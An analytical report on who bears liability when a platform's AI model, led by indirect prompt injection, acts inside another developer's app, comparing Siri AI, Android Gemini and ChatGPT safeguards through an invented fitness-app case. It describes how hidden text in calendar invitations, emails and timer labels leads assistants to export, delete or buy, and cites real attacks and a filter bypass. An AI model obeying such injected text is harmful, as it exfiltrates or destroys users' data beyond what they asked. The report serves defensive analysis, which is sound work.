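# Who answers for harm when a platform's AI model acts inside another developer's app

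## The four parties, the attack and an example case

AI assistants on phones, on computers and in chatbots can now use apps made by other companies. If a user asks for a summary of their week, the model behind the assistant might read their calendar, fetch a step count from a fitness app and write a paragraph. The same model can send a message, delete a record or place an order. Sometimes it does so because an attacker has hidden an instruction in something it read, and the damage occurs inside an app whose developer did nothing unusual. Who is responsible for that damage depends largely on what each party controlled.

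Four parties matter besides the attacker, whom the victim will rarely find. The *platform vendor* runs the operating system or chatbot and sets the rules for how the model reaches apps. The *model provider* built the model. The *app developer* made the app whose data or functions the model uses. The *user* made the request and may have tapped a button to approve what followed. A *platform model* is a model that a vendor offers to apps or lets act in them. An *app function* is an action or data query that a developer exposes for such a model to call. The vendor's *permission framework* determines which model may call which function, and when the user must first see a *confirmation*, a prompt to approve the call.

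Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, identifies nearly the same parties: a model provider, an integrator who wraps the model in an agent, the owners of the tools it uses, and the end user. Burgess places responsibility on whoever receives something and chooses to act on it. The integrator could have declined to act on the model's reply, the tool's owner could have refused the call, and the user could have chosen not to use the assistant. Burgess puts the heaviest duty on the agent's owner, which for a phone's assistant would presumably mean the platform vendor. But this is a theory of causes, not a statement of law, and because every party could have refused something, it gives little help in dividing damages among them.

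### Who fills each role in real products

Gemini on Android is the simplest arrangement, because Google is both platform vendor and model provider. Even there, the company that sold the phone may be neither. Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence* on 10 November that Google's assistant features were reaching more phones, including Motorola's Signature 27. The seller may also be the app developer. On Samsung's Galaxy S26, for example, a user can ask Gemini for pictures of their cat, and Gemini fetches them from Samsung's own Gallery app (McCullough, 2026, *The Intelligent OS*).

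OpenAI also holds both roles for apps inside ChatGPT, although it doesn't run a phone platform. The user names an app in a message, or ChatGPT suggests one. According to OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT prompts the user to connect an app the first time they use it, so that they know what data the app may receive. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) counted 122 such apps in December 2025 and 888 by May 2026.

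Siri AI, the assistant that Apple shipped with iOS 27 in September 2026, is harder to sort. Apple is plainly the platform vendor, but it is less clear who developed the model. In a joint statement with Apple in January, Google (2026) said that Apple would base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* cites a Bloomberg report that the largest of these models derives from a specialised version of Gemini, which Apple licenses for about $1 billion a year. But according to 9to5Mac, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, told reporters that Apple uses neither the models Google deploys to its own customers nor Google's means of serving them.

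These accounts are compatible, since Google supplied the foundation and Apple offers the resulting model under its own name. But they don't establish which company "built" the model if a weakness in it causes harm, and the joint statement doesn't cover who would pay. For Siri AI, the model provider is therefore best treated as Apple, with Google as its supplier, and anyone bringing a claim would want to see the contract between them.

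### How a planted sentence becomes a function call

A language model takes in a single sequence of text and produces more text. For an assistant, the sequence includes the vendor's standing instructions, descriptions of the available app functions, and the user's request. If the user asks about their week, the assistant's software fetches their calendar entries and adds them to the same sequence. The model then produces either a reply to the user or a structured request that names a function and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software reads that structured request and runs the function if the permission framework allows it.

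Suppose one of the calendar entries contains a sentence telling the assistant to export the user's health records to a certain address. As Scientific American explains, the model receives this sentence in the same stream as the user's own instructions. It may continue the text as though the user had asked for an export, and generate a request to call the export function. The app then receives a properly formed call from a caller it has reason to trust, without anyone having broken into the app or stolen a password.

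Older software has a decent defense against this kind of trick. A well-written database program sends commands and data separately, so it treats a command typed into the "name" field as a name. A language model has no such separation. Vendors mark off the fetched text and train their models to distrust instructions inside it, which helps, but the markings are just more input, and the training only makes the model more likely to distrust those instructions. The model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in an email or an invitation, because an outsider's instruction such as "Please reply by Friday" is often exactly what the user wants the assistant to deal with.

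Security researchers call the technique indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* similarly defines prompt injection as malicious instructions that an attacker embeds in content one of the company's models is likely to process. The planted commands are *injected instructions*.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) give the best demonstration for this report's purposes in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. They attacked Google's live Gemini assistants by sending emails, shared documents and meeting invitations, then asking ordinary questions such as what was coming up that week. Their 14 attacks included deleting calendar events, extracting emails, opening the windows in an apartment and starting a video stream through Zoom, which is another company's app. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, using a scoring scheme they had adapted from car security.

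The researchers ran every test on their own accounts, so the study shows that the attack worked on a product in public use but does not measure how often criminals try it. They reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days and later added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that screens for injected text. Its statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had the attacks on video. The researchers thought mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

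Scientific American also describes EchoLeak, a similar attack that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email contained hidden instructions, Copilot followed them when the recipient later asked about something unrelated, and the data was sent out through an image that the software loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it. The programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb is that an assistant is exposed to this kind of attack if it can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out. An assistant with access to a calendar, a health app and an export function meets all three conditions.

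In ChatGPT, all the connected apps share one conversation. Wang and colleagues found that injected text can enter through one app, stay in the conversation and take effect later through another. The developer whose app did the damage may never have handled the attacker's text, and an investigator who examines only that app will miss how the text got in.

It also matters what the injected instructions change. They can alter the details of an action the user wanted, such as sending the user's pizza to a stranger's address, or they can cause a different action to run, such as placing an order when the user asked for a summary. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns of both kinds of change, saying that injected text might change a delivery address, place an order or send a message.

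Choosing the wrong action and choosing the right action with the wrong inputs require different safeguards. Google designed Gemini to keep to the apps and actions relevant to the user's task, and a restriction like that has a fair chance of stopping a purchase when the user only wanted a summary. It does little to stop a pizza from going to the wrong address, because the user did ask for a pizza. Preventing that error depends on a confirmation that displays the address and a user who reads it. An investigator therefore needs to know the inputs and the wording of any prompt the user saw, as well as which function ran.

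### Three routes into an app

How much a developer could have done about an attack depends on how the model got into the app in the first place.

A developer can call the platform model from the app's own code, which gives the developer more control than any other arrangement. Apple's Foundation Models framework, for instance, lets an app send text to the model on the device and use the reply. The developer writes the instructions, picks the data and decides what the app does with the answer. An attacker can still inject instructions, for example through a customer review that the app asks the model to summarise, but the developer chose to give the model that review and chose which functions it could call.

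Alternatively, the developer exposes functions and the assistant decides when to call them. Apple calls such a function an App Intent, and Android calls it an AppFunction. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* compares an AppFunction to a tool in the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside services. OpenAI built its kit for ChatGPT apps on the same standard. Diaz (2026) reported in *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too* that Google opened a preview in October of the Connected Apps Platform, another way to connect apps to Gemini.

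The developer of an exposed function decides what it does and how to describe it, but the vendor's software determines what else the model reads before calling it, and the developer generally can't see that. The user may not have picked the app. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) collects early reactions to Apple's latest tools. One developer notes there that a request to "change the ride address" will find the ride-sharing app without the user naming it. Another observes that one App Intent often serves both as a tool for Siri AI and as an action in Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations by hand. A function written for people building shortcuts can therefore be called by a model that has just read a stranger's email. Developers can now also supply "skills", text files that guide Siri AI through longer jobs, so they can write some of the model's instructions too.

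The remaining route needs nothing from the developer, because the assistant operates the app's screen as a person would. McCullough pitched this to developers as reach with "zero code". Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* that Gemini opens the app on a virtual screen, taps through it and stops before checkout so that the user can confirm. The feature started in March 2026 with six apps. By November, Siddiqui found 134 on Google's list, 20 of them only in a test version of Android. Some of the listed apps, such as Microsoft Word, did not yet work with the feature.

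Google's assistant can operate an app this way only if the app is on the list, so Google decides which apps its assistant may operate. A developer on this route has written no function or description for the model. The app may well show an "Are you sure?" box, but an assistant that operates the screen can press its button like any other, and Google's own safeguards are the main thing preventing that. It is hard to see what the developer did wrong here, unless the app already protected human users poorly.

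### The invented case

The following case is invented and involves none of the companies above. It uses exposed functions, where control is most evenly split and blame is hardest to assign.

A fitness app stores heart-rate readings and medication notes. Its developer has exposed functions to the platform's assistant, including ones that export records, delete them and buy a coaching plan. An attacker sends a calendar invitation with hidden text to 1,200 of the app's users. Each of them later asks the assistant to summarise their week. The assistant reads the invitation along with everything else in the calendar, follows the hidden text and calls the app's functions. There are three harms:

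- **Harm A.** The heart-rate and medication notes of all 1,200 users go to a stranger.
- **Harm B.** One user loses three years of records. Restoring them costs €900.
- **Harm C.** The same user incurs a €400 charge for a coaching plan after tapping "confirm".

One person has therefore lost €1,300. The other 1,199 have lost control of their medical information but no money, and will need a different sort of claim. In each case the only request was for a summary, and the hidden text changed which action ran. Harm C differs in that a person approved something before the money moved.

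The example case assumes four more facts. The platform had rated the export as low-risk, so its permission framework did not prompt the users before the records were exported. The developer had not added its own confirmation step to any function, so the "confirm" button in Harm C belonged to the platform. The vendor had received a report of this kind of attack five months earlier. A separate company supplied the model.

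The five-month delay makes it easier to prove that the vendor knew about this kind of attack than that it was at fault. The delay looks bad because Google asked for only 90 days to deal with the Gemini findings. But the vendor received a report about a kind of attack, not about this fitness app, and no vendor has a fix that stops every injected instruction.

The developer did nothing unusual, but its position is weaker than that suggests. OpenAI's developer guidance, *Security & Privacy*, tells developers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers and to use the platform's confirmation prompts for destructive actions. If the platform in the invented case gave similar advice, a delete function with no confirmation may have been common and still have fallen short of that advice.

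No product on sale in December 2026 matches the case exactly. Siri AI comes closest to having a separate model supplier, but until November it could act in other companies' apps only within categories that Apple had defined. Apple has since opened a preview for apps' own custom actions. *Apple opens Siri AI to all developers* (Rijo, 2026) reported that developers cannot submit apps that use it to the App Store until spring 2027, and that Apple has not yet published the terms. In the European Union, Siri AI was still missing from iPhones and iPads in early November, according to Antipov (2026), in *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать*. On Android and in ChatGPT the functions are live, but the vendor and the model provider are the same company. If the example case is applied to those platforms, the vendor also carries whatever share would have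 fallen on the model's supplier, and has no outside supplier to recover it from.

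## Which safety checks Apple runs and which it leaves to developers

In the example case, 1,200 people's medical notes went to a stranger and nobody asked those people first. To decide whether the vendor or the developer is to blame, an investigator has to know whose job it was to ask. Apple described how it divides such work with developers in *Secure your app*, a session at its annual developer conference in June 2026. The session uses an invented app called Loose Leaf, a social network for tea drinkers. Its assistant reads the user's calendar, chooses guests from friends' profiles and orders the tea. In one of the session's attacks, a calendar event contains hidden text instructing the model to delete the user's data. This is nearly the same as Harm B, so since June a developer on Apple's platforms would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen that harm.

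The speakers ask developers to list every source of text that an outsider can write to. In Loose Leaf, these are the friend feed and the calendar, since anyone can send an invitation. They then ask developers to work out what each action would do if it ran against the user's wishes. Ordering tea costs money, posting to the public feed can leak private information, and deleting a photo may lose it for good if the app has no undo.

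Apple divides safeguards into deterministic and probabilistic. A deterministic safeguard is ordinary code that runs at a fixed point every time, and Apple recommends starting with these because their guarantees are easier to audit. A probabilistic safeguard makes the model less likely to obey injected instructions, but a well-built injection can still get past it. The speakers call indirect prompt injection "an active research area" and say the best approach for now is to understand and reduce an app's exposure. A successful injection is therefore only weak evidence of fault, weaker than the absence of a check that ordinary code could have performed.

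### How Apple decides when Siri AI must ask

Siri AI reaches apps through App Intents, and until November most of those had to follow a *schema*, Apple's template for a common action such as deleting photos or creating a timer. The schema sets the action's purpose and inputs, and the developer writes the code that performs it. Once an App Intent adopts a schema, Siri's model can call it as a tool.

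Adopting the schema also automatically attaches what Apple calls risk metadata, an internal record of the action's side effects. Deleting things and sending data out count as risky, and updating content that the user shares with others can too.

When the model picks an action, the system assesses the overall risk before running anything, using this record and the system's current "dynamic" state. If the risk is high, the user sees a confirmation prompt. If the user declines, the system blocks the action without calling the app's code.

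Apple's photo-deletion example is an easy case. Loose Leaf's delete function adopts the photo-deletion schema and inherits its destructive side effect, so a confirmation is likely if a stranger's post leads the model to try to delete the user's pictures.

Even setting a timer can be part of an attack, because the schema lets the model label the timer with any text. Injected instructions could make Siri create a timer whose label contains further instructions. These do nothing until the user later asks which timers are running. The label then enters the model's input, and the attack resumes in a conversation where the original email or invitation never appeared. Apple therefore can't treat timers as always safe, but requiring confirmation for every timer would be absurd. Apple says the system uses its current state to decide these in-between cases.

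The session doesn't list what makes up the current state. Its examples suggest that it matters whether the model has recently taken in outside content, but developers can't look up the rule. Apple says only that riskier actions are "more likely" to trigger a confirmation. In a June forum answer, *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer was similarly careful, writing that Siri "may" automatically confirm schema actions with side effects, like deletions.

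Apple's confirmation is a deterministic check that runs in ordinary code outside the model, so injected text can't override it. But developers don't know its threshold and can't predict whether a given call will produce a prompt. If they rely entirely on Siri to confirm a deletion, they have no guarantee that the user will be asked.

Developers don't have to leave it there. The same forum answer says that an action can request its own confirmation from inside its code, and *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, another June answer on Apple's forum, says that developers can configure confirmations and unlock rules on top of those the system triggers. Apple's *App Intents updates* lists some finer tools:

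- A developer can make a confirmation conditional, so that it appears only in certain circumstances.
- A developer can mark items as shared or public, and the system will then prompt before a destructive or sensitive action on them.
- A developer can make an action undoable.

Undo deserves more attention than it gets in the session, because it still helps when a user has approved a confirmation without noticing something odd, provided the app kept the data.

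### Rules for a locked phone

Siri also responds from the lock screen, where Apple is concerned with a different attacker, someone holding another person's phone. To guard against this, each action has an authentication policy that can require the user to unlock the device before the action runs.

For a custom App Intent, the developer sets this policy. An action that adopts a schema gets the schema's default, which Apple chose based on how sensitive the action and its data are. The developer can override that default only with a stricter rule. Suppose deleting photos requires an unlocked phone by default. A developer who tries to allow it on a locked phone gets a build error showing the least strict rule Apple allows.

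This arrangement is much clearer than the one for confirmations. Apple sets the minimum, and the developer is responsible for anything above it. The developer can find out what the minimum is, tighten it, and test the result on a locked phone.

An unlock rule does little against the attack in the example case, though. Injected instructions act during a session the phone's owner started, usually on a phone the owner has already unlocked. If someone asks for a weekly summary hands-free while the phone is locked, an unlock rule on the export function would at least interrupt the attack. But most people would assume Siri needed the phone unlocked to read their calendar, and would unlock it.

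### What a developer builds when the agent is its own

In Apple's Foundation Models framework, by contrast, the app's own code runs the loop between the model and its tools. Apple provides points in that loop where developers can insert checks, and developers decide what happens at those points.

One such point, called onToolCall, comes after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs. Apple guarantees that the developer's code will run there, and if that code raises an error, the tool never runs. In the Loose Leaf sample, the code checks the tool's name. If the tool is the one that orders tea, the app asks the user to confirm and raises an error if the user refuses. The developer has to write the confirmation prompt, because the function for it in Apple's sample is a placeholder.

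The sample also shows how easily a developer could miss something. It checks for the tea-ordering tool by name and lets every other tool run without confirmation. One of those tools posts messages to a public feed, and the speakers had said a few minutes earlier that it could leak private information. The sample is a teaching example and shouldn't be expected to be complete, but a developer who copied it would have an app that could post a user's private information without asking. It would be safer to require confirmation for every tool unless the developer has exempted it.

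Another insertion point, historyTransform, lets the developer alter the text before the model reads it. Apple uses it to mark untrusted text, a technique called *spotlighting*. When the feed tool returns posts written by strangers, the app wraps them in tags marking them as untrusted. The app adds the tags every time, but they don't always work, because an attacker can write text designed to cancel them out. Apple still recommends the technique because some models may respond to the tags better than others.

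The app can remove sensitive data at the same point. Loose Leaf's past orders may contain names and addresses, so the app replaces these with a placeholder before passing the order history to the model. Apple reasons that data which never reaches the model can't leak from it. That holds for whatever the app removes, but the developer writes the removal function, and a function that catches email addresses might miss a medication name in a free-text note. Redaction also limits what the assistant can do, because it can't summarise medication notes that the app has removed.

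Changes made at this point last for only one pass through the model. On the next pass, the model receives the original text unless the app changes it again. If a developer marks a stranger's post once and assumes the mark will stay, the model will read the unmarked text for the rest of the task. Apple offers a way to store changes that take a lot of computation to repeat, but the developer has to use it.

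The developer may also choose the model. Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question-and-answer session from the same conference, explains that an app can use the framework to send data to a third party's model, naming Anthropic and Google as examples. Apple's promises about Private Cloud Compute, the servers it uses for requests too heavy for the device, do not cover this data. The third party's own data practices apply instead, and Apple tells the developer to disclose this to users. A developer that chose the model provider can hardly claim later that the platform imposed it.

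None of these insertion points help a developer whose functions Siri AI calls. Siri runs that loop, so Apple decides how to mark the calendar text and what to leave out. The speakers in June said they had used "some of these" techniques in designing Siri AI, but did not say which. In the later session, Apple says it limits what the model may do and treats untrusted content as data rather than instructions. Ordinary code can enforce the limits, but treating content as data remains an aim, because marking it only makes the model more likely to treat it that way.

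### What changed in autumn 2026

Siri AI launched in September with considerably more access than the old Siri. Apple merged Siri with the phone's search screen, so someone who pulls down to look for a contact now also invokes Siri, according to *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), a guide for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The group found the controls over which apps Siri could access confusing.

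Apple then added a setting in iOS 27.2 called "Exclude Apps". Klosowski (2026) explains in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* that the foundation had asked for it because AI features often need cloud processing, so the content of secure messaging apps might leave a phone without the owner's knowledge. The foundation was worried about privacy, but the setting should also limit prompt injection. If exclusion covers actions as well as reading, as the setting's name suggests, an attacker who reaches Siri couldn't use the export and delete functions of a fitness app that the user has excluded.

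The user decides which apps to exclude, but the control is blunt. Excluding the fitness app removes its step counts from a weekly summary. Excluding the calendar would keep a stranger's invitation out of the model's input, but it would also make it pointless to ask Siri about the week. I doubt many users will turn off the feature they bought the phone for, and it would be harsh to blame them for leaving it on.

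The larger change came on 3 November, when Apple released a preview of custom actions. It lets developers mark any App Intent as a tool, with or without a schema. Morgan (2026), in *Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains*, welcomed the end of Apple's preset categories, such as mail, photos and calendar. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*, reported that developers could begin internal testing immediately.

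Apple's June statements don't settle what risk data a custom action gets. In the security session, Apple says that risk metadata is "assigned to all intents", but shortly afterwards says that, technically, the schemas have it, and a custom action has no schema. Apple is most direct in its June forum answer on multi-step confirmations, where it says that a developer who isn't adopting a schema can request confirmation from within the action. It describes automatic confirmation only for actions that do adopt one.

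Both statements predate the preview, and Apple may well have built something since, such as a cautious default rating for every custom action. In June, a developer also asked Apple, in *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, whether an action can declare a risk level that the system respects. The Apple engineer replied that the session was about a different framework and suggested asking on the main forums. That reply doesn't rule it out, but a developer whose custom action deletes or sends something would be unwise to assume that Siri will ask for confirmation first.

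Apple's engineers described other limits on custom actions at an online session on 5 November. Gubarenko (2026) took notes on the session, published as *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26*, and warns that they may contain some inaccuracies. According to the notes, an existing App Intent becomes available to Siri AI only if the developer opts it in. The engineers gave reliability as the reason, since Siri might misunderstand unusual phrasings and opting in encourages developers to test. The opt-in also leaves a record that the developer chose to let the model call that function. An app can expose at most 40 such functions.

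Siri also considers a custom action only when the app is relevant to the context, for example when the user has named the app or has it on screen, or when a search has returned one of its items. This limit could matter more than a risk rating, because injected instructions can't easily call a function that isn't on the model's list. It's less clear how well the limit works against an attacker who tries to bring the app into context.

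Gubarenko reports the engineers' warning that a skill guides the model but doesn't guarantee the order of steps or stop Siri from calling a tool directly. Writing in an app's skill file that Siri must always ask before exporting records therefore makes asking more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The engineers recommended combining steps that must always happen in sequence into one tool, so the export function should contain its own confirmation.

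It is hard for developers to make a stricter version of an action for Siri alone. Tsai quotes a developer who sometimes wants separate versions for Siri AI and Shortcuts, and regrets that there is no way to expose an action only to Siri AI. The extra prompt would therefore also appear for people building their own automations, which gives developers a small reason to leave it out.

Voorhees (2026), in *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs*, reports Apple's advice that schemas remain a developer's best option, since Apple has already made sure that Siri responds to them. Schemas also reduce a developer's safety work because they come with Apple's risk record and a minimum unlock rule. Developers who build a custom alternative have more freedom but may have to supply both themselves.

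### When Apple's own protection fails

Researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, defeated the protections on Apple's on-device model in 76 of 100 attempts. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* estimates that 100,000 to 1 million people were using exposed apps when the researchers found the flaw. They reported it to Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple fixed it in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

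Before the fix, an app developer could not have done anything about the 76%, because Apple runs the model and the filters around it, and developers can neither inspect nor replace them. RSAC adds that Apple says little about how it prevents misuse, so a developer had no obvious way to learn that the protection was weak.

But the success rate measures only how often the researchers could dictate the model's output, which isn't enough by itself to steal anybody's data. What an attacker could do with that output depended on the app. If a fitness app gives the model only the user's own workouts and prints the reply on the screen, an attacker has no easy way in, and the worst result is probably a rude or false summary. If the same app also feeds the model comments from strangers and lets it call an export function, its developer has built a route for the data to leave. A confirmation step in the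 export function's own code would work even if an attacker completely controlled the model.

Only Apple could repair the flaw, but developers could limit the harm to their users. RSAC advised users to update and, until they did, to avoid apps that combined the on-device model with sensitive data. Hardly any users could have followed the second piece of advice, because they generally don't know which model an app calls.

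### Who could have seen the failure

Blame also depends on who could have noticed a problem, and developers get little evidence of one. When a user declines one of Siri's confirmations, the app's code never runs, so the developer doesn't learn if someone is attacking its users. When a call does arrive, Apple's security session doesn't describe any way for the app to tell whether the user saw a prompt. The developer who asked about risk levels in June also asked whether Siri keeps an audit trail of its actions, and got the same redirection.

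Apple's privacy design may make this worse. Gubarenko notes that requests involving custom actions go through Private Cloud Compute, which Apple says retains no data and gives nobody access to it. That's good for users, but it presumably means Apple can't check its servers for what the model had read before it called the export function, so any record would have to come from the phone or the app.

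| Check | Who designs it | Who can change it | Who can see that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI's risk-based confirmation | Apple | Apple; developers can add prompts of their own | The user, if no prompt appears; the app sees only the call |
| Unlock rule for a schema action | Apple | The developer, but only to make it stricter | The developer, by testing on a locked phone |
| Unlock rule for a custom action | The developer | The developer | The developer, by the same test |
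| Confirmation inside an action | The developer | The developer | The developer, if the app keeps records |
| Check before each tool call in the app's own agent | The developer, at a point Apple provides | The developer | The developer, if the app keeps records |
| Marking of untrusted text | Apple for Siri AI; the developer for its own agent | The same company | Often nobody, until a harmful call follows |
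| Removal of sensitive data in the app's own agent | The developer | The developer | The developer, by inspecting what the model receives |
| Opt-in for custom actions | Apple requires it; the developer decides | The developer | The developer, by reviewing which actions it exposed |
| Exclude Apps | Apple | The user | The user, if Siri AI still uses the app |
| Filters on the on-device model | Apple | Apple | Apple and outside researchers |

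If the vendor in the example case works the way Apple does, the check that failed in Harm A is the vendor's risk-based confirmation. Apple lists sending data out as a dangerous side effect, so a low risk rating for a function that exports medical notes would be hard to defend. The dynamic part of the evaluation should also have helped, because the model had just read an invitation from a stranger. Only the vendor could change the rating or the dynamic evaluation, and the developer may never have known the rating.

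Raising an export function's rating so that users see a prompt is a far smaller job than stopping every injection, which makes the five months between the report and the attack look worse. If the rating belongs to a schema, as it does at Apple, the vendor could presumably have raised it for every app at once.

The developer could still have requested a confirmation inside the export function, and its failure to do so matters more if the function was a custom action. On Apple's platform it might well have been one, because exporting heart-rate readings doesn't obviously fit a category like mail or calendar. In that case, the investigator should also ask why the function was available at all, since the users asked about their week and didn't name the fitness app. The app may have been on the screen, or a search may have turned up a logged workout. If neither was true for most of the 1,200 users,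 the vendor's context limit failed too.

For Harm B, it matters whether the platform showed a prompt before the deletion, but the developer can't tell this from the call it received. An undo function, which was up to the developer to build, would probably have saved the user the €900. Marking records as shared or public wouldn't have helped, since these were private.

In Harm C the platform's check did run, so the dispute is about the wording of the prompt and how much a tap on "confirm" should count. The separate model supplier designed none of the deterministic checks, and its part is limited to how well the model resists injected text.

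An agreement between the companies, such as Apple's with its developers, can shift the cost away from the company that ran the failed check. To find out which check failed, the developer needs documents showing the export function's rating on the day of the attack, the rule that combined that rating with the state of the phone, and any change the vendor made after the report arrived. Probably only the vendor has these documents.

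## Who controls access to app functions on Android, on Windows and in ChatGPT

Siri AI's main check depends on what an action would do, while Android's depends on which program is making the call. A check on the caller does not stop the attack in the example case, because the caller is the platform's own assistant.

### What an Android app opens, and to whom

A developer who wants Gemini to use part of an Android app writes the code for a function and describes it in a file that ships with the app. Android indexes the description. An assistant can then find the function in the index and send Android a request to run it. Every call passes through Android, which can block it before any of the app's code runs.

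The caller needs a permission called EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS, which allows one program to act for the user inside other apps. Google's current list of permissions limits it to privileged system apps, which come built into the phone's software, and apps whose signing certificates are on a list in that software. A signing certificate identifies an app's developer. A game downloaded from the store therefore can't call the fitness app's functions. Google's developer reference page, *android.app.appfunctions*, describes the permitted callers as trusted, but Gemini keeps that status even after it has read a stranger's invitation.

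In March 2026 a developer writing as utzcoz traced a call through Android's published source code. The system first confirms the caller's identity and applies any rules an employer has set. It then checks the permission, the access setting for that particular assistant and app, and whether the function is switched on. If these checks pass, it calls the app. None of these steps depends on what the function does, so Android treats a request to delete three years of records the same way as a request for a step count. Only Gemini or the app itself can ask the user about the deletion.

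Few developers could use the whole system in 2026. As of May, Google was still privately testing Gemini's use of these functions with apps it had selected. If the fitness app in the example had been one of them, Google could have asked what the app's export function did. Developers in the United States also have the newer Connected Apps Platform. *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search* (Rao, 2026) reported that Gemini and Google's search engine already had more than 50 connected apps in October, and that the mindfulness app Calm would join them.

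### Whether a developer can refuse some callers

In 2024, Android developers could refuse some callers of their app functions but not others. Fahrezi's *Add AppFunctions related permissions*, a change to Android's source code, created two permissions. EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS was for preinstalled assistants, and developers could refuse callers that held it. EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS_TRUSTED was for system software that met Android's privacy requirements, and developers could not refuse callers that held it. According to Android Authority's *Android 16 could give Gemini the power over apps Assistant never got* (2024), the first would go to the Google app, which runs Gemini, and the second to a background component called Android System Intelligence. A developer could therefore have blocked Gemini but not Android System Intelligence.

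That choice no longer seems to exist. An August 2026 version of Google's *AppFunctionManager* lists two permissions, EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS and EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS_SYSTEM, but mentions neither a "trusted" permission nor a way to refuse callers. Google's public list of permissions also omits the "trusted" permission, but this is weak evidence that it was removed, because the list omits the SYSTEM permission too.

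Android used to tell an app function which app was calling it and supply that app's signing details, so a developer could have written code to refuse calls from Gemini. Google strongly recommends against treating callers differently. From Android 17, the system always leaves the caller's name blank and lists its signing details as unknown, so the developer can't use the caller's identity to refuse a call.

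Google says it made the change so that functions behave predictably for everyone. The change probably also stops developers from favouring one company's assistant over another's. But it means the fitness app can't record which assistant exported its users' notes.

Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* nevertheless tells developers that they are "fully in control" when they use AppFunctions. They do control what each function does and whether it is available. A developer can leave a function out, or ship it switched off and let users turn it on inside the app. From Android 17, a developer can also make a function available only while a particular screen is open. Google offers this for functions that make sense only at certain moments, but it would also work well as a safeguard. If the export function had been available only while the export screen was open, a request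 for a weekly summary could not normally have triggered it.

Developers can also decide whether Gemini starts with access to their apps. Since version 37.2 of Android's programming interface, they have been able to declare that an app supports "runtime user control". Android then no longer gives a caller such as Gemini permanent access when the user installs the app. Otherwise, Android grants "always allow" by default, and users who object have to find the setting and change it. Google says it will stop honouring the declaration in a future version, presumably because every app will then have to support user control.

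Google chose a permissive default, and the developer could have changed it with a short entry in the app's configuration file. A court might count the default against Google and the failure to change it against the developer. But the access settings that utzcoz found apply to each pair of assistant and app, not to each function. A user who wants step counts in a weekly summary would probably give Gemini access to the fitness app, and permanent access would also cover the export function.

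According to utzcoz, Android records each call on the phone and deletes the record after seven days. The record includes the names of the assistant and the app, the time, the duration and a link back to the conversation, but not the function's name or its inputs. It could show that Gemini called the fitness app at 9:14, but not whether Gemini requested a step count or exported everything. An investigator would need the app's own logs for that, and would have to copy Android's record within about a week of the call. utzcoz read source code from March, so Google may have changed these details.

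### Google's advice on injected instructions

Google's *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, a page of security advice for Android developers, warns that an attacker could trick a model into deleting all of a user's tasks, which is similar to Harm B.

Google's most useful advice is to limit how much a model can reach. If an app has permission to read the user's contacts, for example, Google tells the developer to give the model a tool that finds one contact by name, rather than the whole contact list. An attacker who takes over the model then needs a name to look up a contact, and can't copy the list in a single call. The attacker could still call the tool repeatedly with common names, so this reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it.

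The same approach would have helped the fitness app. A function that returned only the few totals needed for a weekly summary would have been enough. If the developer also wanted an export function, that function could have sent the file only to the email address on the user's account and accepted no address from the model. The hidden text could not then have caused the notes to be sent straight to a stranger, although it might have led the model to try sending them through another app. This safeguard takes little work and doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack, but only the developer could have built it.

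Besides keeping tools narrow, Google asks developers to require a person's approval before purchases, messages and changes to settings. It also asks them to check the model's output before acting on it, mark outside text as untrusted, and test the app by planting instructions in it. Marking text as untrusted has the same weakness as on Apple's platforms.

Google puts all these duties on the app developer, but it wrote the page for apps that contain their own model. A developer who only exposes functions to Gemini can't mark the calendar text or write Gemini's standing instructions. That developer can still write narrow functions, ask for approval inside them and test them.

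Google's examples make it harder to blame a developer for missing this. In its overview of AppFunctions, the sample code for a note-taking app includes a function that returns every note the user has. In another example, the assistant finds a recipe in an email and adds the ingredients to a shopping list in a different app. This is a harmless version of the attack's route, from text somebody else wrote to an action in another company's app. Neither example includes a confirmation step. They are meant to teach the basics, but a developer who copied them would end up with the broad access that Google's security page warns against.

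A developer could also cite one of Google's own rules against it. On its security page, Google tells app developers: "Never allow an LLM to directly initiate sensitive actions without user consent." Gemini is also an LLM, so if it exported medical notes without the user's consent, Google would have to explain why its own assistant didn't need to meet that standard.

### When Gemini operates the screen

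Google's *Android Computer Control* describes Computer Control, the company's screen automation framework. A preinstalled assistant requests a session covering up to six apps. The first time the assistant tries to use an app, Android asks the user for permission. The app then runs on a virtual screen in the background while the assistant takes screenshots, works out what to press, and sends taps, swipes and typed text. The user can take over, and the assistant can also hand control back.

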